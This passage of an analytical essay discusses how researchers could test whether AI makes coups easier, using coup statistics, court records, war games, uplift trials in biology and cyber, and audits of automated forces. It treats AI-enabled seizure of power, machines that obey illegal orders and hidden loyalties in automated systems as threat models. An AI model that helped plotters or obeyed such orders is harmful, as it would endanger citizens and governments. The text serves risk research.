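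A fall in coup attempts would be just as hard to detect. If AI helped rulers enough to cut attempts by a quarter, from 3 to 2.25 a year, confirming the drop would take about 30 years. If AI made outsiders more willing to attempt coups while helping rulers catch them, the number of attempts might not change.

Scholars also disagree about which events to count. When Albrecht and colleagues built their own list, they dropped 34 of Powell and Thyne's coups and added 37 others. The total hardly changed, but about one event a year is in dispute, which is more than the 0.75 coups a year that a 25 per cent rise from the current rate would add.

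### Who tries, and which plots anyone sees

The success rate is an even poorer guide than the number of attempts, because weaker groups also attempt coups when the odds improve. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* finds that the expected chance of success significantly affects whether anyone attempts a coup.

Suppose groups attempt a coup only if they have at least a 50 per cent chance of success. Five groups have a 60 per cent chance, ten have 50 per cent and twenty have 40 per cent. Fifteen groups try, and on average eight succeed, or 53 per cent. If AI then adds 10 percentage points to every group's chance, all 35 groups try and on average 19.5 succeed, or 56 per cent. Successful coups have more than doubled, but the success rate has barely changed, and it would take thousands of attempts to detect the difference.

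Political scientists can partly correct for this with a selection model, which jointly estimates what leads to a coup attempt and what makes it succeed. Powell used one to study coup-proofing in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, with worldwide data from 1961 to 2000. Such models work best when some factor affects whether plotters try but not whether they succeed. AI would probably affect both, so it would be hard to separate its effect on attempts from its effect on success.

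The rank of plotters might change sooner than the number of coups. If AI gives officers outside the political elite skills they lacked, they should lead a larger share of coup attempts. But their share was rising before AI could have helped. Albrecht and colleagues found that such officers led 36 of the 54 attempts since 2000, or 67 per cent, compared with 60 per cent since 1950. Confirming a further rise to 80 per cent would take about 70 attempts, or 23 years at the current rate. Heavy battlefield losses could produce the same pattern, as they may have in Niger in August 2026.

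The result would also depend on who counts as an outsider. According to De Bruin's data, 49 of the coups that Albrecht and colleagues attribute to outsiders involved a general, and 40 of the coups they attribute to insiders did not.

Most plots never become attempts, and researchers are most likely to miss those that don't. Ben Hammou, Powell and Sellers (2023), in *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups*, searched for coups and plots in Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia between 1949 and 1968. They used Arabic newspapers, memoirs, declassified intelligence reports and specialist histories as well as the Western news sources that most datasets rely on. They found 40 plots, while two major datasets that include plots list six each. The extra sources made almost no difference to the count of successful coups, and other datasets already had all twelve of Syria's.

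The number of recorded conspiracies can rise because people search harder for them, even if plotting hasn't increased. Between a version of the Cline Center's registry that ended in 2023 and the latest one, the number of successful coups grew by 7 per cent, failed attempts by 16 per cent and conspiracies by 37 per cent. AI could widen this gap if it helped historians search foreign archives or police uncover plots that would once have stayed secret. A rise in announced conspiracies could mean more plotting, better policing or more invented plots.

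### Evidence that could come sooner

Other kinds of evidence do not require decades of data on coups. Each is useful only if some results would support the claim and others would weaken it.

| Evidence | Result that should raise belief in the claim | Result that should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Court records and seized messages | AI does jobs that human recruits did in similar earlier plots, and plots need fewer people | Plotters use AI often but recruit as many people as before |
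| Accidental gaps in network coverage | Garrisons that receive a false AI-made announcement follow it, while similar garrisons out of reach do not | Garrisons follow the nearest strong unit, whatever messages reach them |
| War games with officers | Officers switch sides when they learn that colleagues received the same AI advice, even if a strong guard is loyal | Learning this changes nothing once a strong guard is loyal |
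| Uplift trials | Small teams with AI complete whole tasks that otherwise need large teams, against opponents who also have AI | AI improves written plans and early steps but not completion |
| Audits of automated forces | One office can deploy armed machines alone, and they obey illegal test orders | Several independent officials must approve, and the machines refuse such orders |
| Expert forecasts | Forecasters with good records raise their estimates as evidence comes in | The same forecasters lower them |

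Court records come closest to showing what plotters do. Researchers could read indictments, testimony and seized messages, and record each task, who did it, whether AI helped and how many people knew the plan. They could then compare these plots with similar ones from before chatbots. Whoever judges how many people each task needed should not know which period the plot came from.

Finding AI on a plotter's phone would be weak evidence that AI helps plotters, because many officers use it for ordinary work. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI substantially helps plotters, and expects to find AI-written documents on 60 per cent of seized phones if it does and 50 per cent if it doesn't. Finding such documents on one phone should raise her estimate only to 23 per cent. If she instead found a plot in which AI had done all the staff work, which she thought six times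 as likely if the claim were true, her estimate should rise to 60 per cent.

Court records cover mainly the plots that failed or that somebody reported. Courts in a dictatorship may also accept forged messages, which AI makes easier to produce. AI companies could fill some of the gaps from their own logs. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) recommends a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. A similar database for coups would need much tighter access, since a ruler could use it to hunt down critics who had only asked an AI questions.

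Natural experiments avoid some of these problems, because who receives a message depends on chance. Hills block radio and phone signals regardless of politics, and a ship's anchor can cut an undersea cable. If some garrisons lost their connection by accident during a coup, researchers could compare them with similar garrisons that stayed connected. Deliberate shutdowns are much weaker evidence, because governments impose them when they expect trouble.

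News reports can mislead researchers even when connectivity is random. Earlier studies linked phone coverage to insurgent violence, but, as Ben Hammou and colleagues recount, Nils Weidmann showed that part of the link arose because international media were more likely to report violence where phones worked. A study of AI could have the same bias, so researchers should take each garrison's behaviour from military records where they can. Researchers would also have few coups to study. Comparing dozens of garrisons within one coup provides more data than recording only whether the coup succeeded, but garrisons watch one another, so their choices are not independent.

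### War games with officers

A war game could test Singh's theory more directly, because researchers can change one condition and hold everything else constant. Officers would play commanders in a fictional country during a coup. An AI system would advise all of them that the coup has won, and half would also learn that every other commander had received the same advice. Within each half, some would face a strong presidential guard loyal to the ruler and others would not.

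If expectations decide coups, officers playing the game should join more often when they know their colleagues received the same advice. If force decides them, the guard should affect officers' choices more and the shared advice less. Researchers would need about 75 officers in each of two versions of the game to detect a rise in joining from 40 to 60 per cent, and recruiting them would be much easier than waiting for the same number of new coups.

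However, officers in a game risk nothing. Money prizes could give them something to lose but could not reproduce the fear of joining a failed coup. The easiest people to recruit, such as retired officers in democracies, may also think differently from officers who have lived through several coups.

Testing serving officers in a dictatorship would be more realistic but could endanger them, because the government might treat a choice in the game as evidence of disloyalty. Researchers should not expose anyone to that risk, and they should never send real units false orders to see who obeys.

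### What uplift trials in other fields can teach

An uplift trial gives one randomly chosen group access to AI and compares it with a group that has only the usual tools. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most demanding so far. In that trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters. Independent judges scored the work without knowing who had used AI.

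Only 4 of the 77 people with AI finished the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. But the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. With so few people finishing, a trial of this size would reliably detect an effect on completion only if AI raised the rate to 20 per cent or more. The result therefore rules out a very large effect in mid-2025, but not a moderate one.

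Tests on a computer produced a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it on tasks that included multiple-choice questions, written answers and coding, but no laboratory work. A study of coups could easily leave a similar gap if it had experts grade written plans instead of checking whether anyone would follow them.

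The cyber security trial by Aguirre and colleagues shows how quickly such results can become outdated. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, half of them with AI. AI's effects on completing a whole attack were mostly statistically insignificant, and hardly anyone finished the harder attacks. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Half of the AI users had requests refused, which slowed them down.

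The trial's results appeared in May 2026. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to newer AI agents that were available in April. The agents solved each one in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. Even an accurate finding of no uplift may therefore not apply to the tools on sale when people read it. Researchers should repeat the same tasks with each new generation of AI.

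Sperisen and colleagues also want future tests to include active defenders, who may have AI of their own. This is essential for coups. In a harmless laboratory game, teams could try to persuade strangers to take a joint action in secret, while each stranger could earn a reward by reporting the team. Researchers could give AI to the teams, to the monitors trying to catch them, to both or to neither, and find the size of the smallest team that usually succeeds. If AI helped small teams succeed only when the monitors lacked it, the main danger would be unequal access, as Davidson and colleagues argue.

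No ethical trial could ask people to plan the overthrow of a real government, because it might train the participants and its records could help others plan a coup. Researchers could use simulated tasks instead, but these leave out much of what makes a coup hard, including fear, old friendships and command over armed men. A large effect in a simulation would show that AI can help with secrecy and persuasion, but not that an army would follow the plotters.

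### Audits and forecasts

Machines can replace soldiers in a coup only if a small group can deploy them, and inspectors could check this before any coup. For each automated force, they could work out the smallest number of people whose cooperation would be enough to deploy it. They would need to know who can give orders, change the software, maintain the machines and stop them. They could also give copies of the system illegal orders in a simulation to see whether it obeys.

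Repeated audits would show whether the smallest group able to stage a coup with a capital's automated force was shrinking. If it fell from 150 people to five, the claim would become much more plausible, even if nobody had attempted a coup. If it stayed at 150, better AI would matter less. These audits would measure what plotters could do, but not whether anyone wants to do it.

The main difficulty is getting access to this evidence. Armies have good reasons to keep these details secret. For example, a published list of the people who could deploy the machines would help a plotter. Outside inspectors could instead report privately to a legislature or court, but they might miss a secret loyalty built into the machines, and a head of state who wanted obedient machines could refuse to let them in. A refusal would be a reason for concern, though governments also refuse inspections for ordinary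 security reasons.

Expert forecasts can combine all this evidence, but researchers have to check the forecasters' accuracy. Coups are too rare to be the only test. If one forecaster expects three attempts a year and another expects 3.75, it could take decades to tell which is more accurate. It would be better to score them on events that should come earlier, such as a court describing AI doing a plotter's staff work, or an army deploying armed robots that need no operator. Researchers should recruit both AI experts and scholars of coups, and ask them to write down beforehand which results would change their minds.

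Statistical models offer a baseline for such forecasts because they estimate how many coups to expect from conditions unrelated to AI. The students at the London School of Economics found that their model could identify countries at risk but not predict when a coup would happen. It missed the storming of Brazil's government buildings in 2023 and the Capitol attack. Its raw estimate for Haiti in 2024 was only about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but that was unusually high for the country, and the students record a coup there weeks later.

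If coups became common in countries that such a model rated as safe, a new cause, possibly AI, would probably be responsible. Court records could help show whether AI was involved. But because the model's ratings are based on fragile institutions and politically powerful armies, it might also miss a self-coup in a stable democracy where the government had automated its forces and offices.
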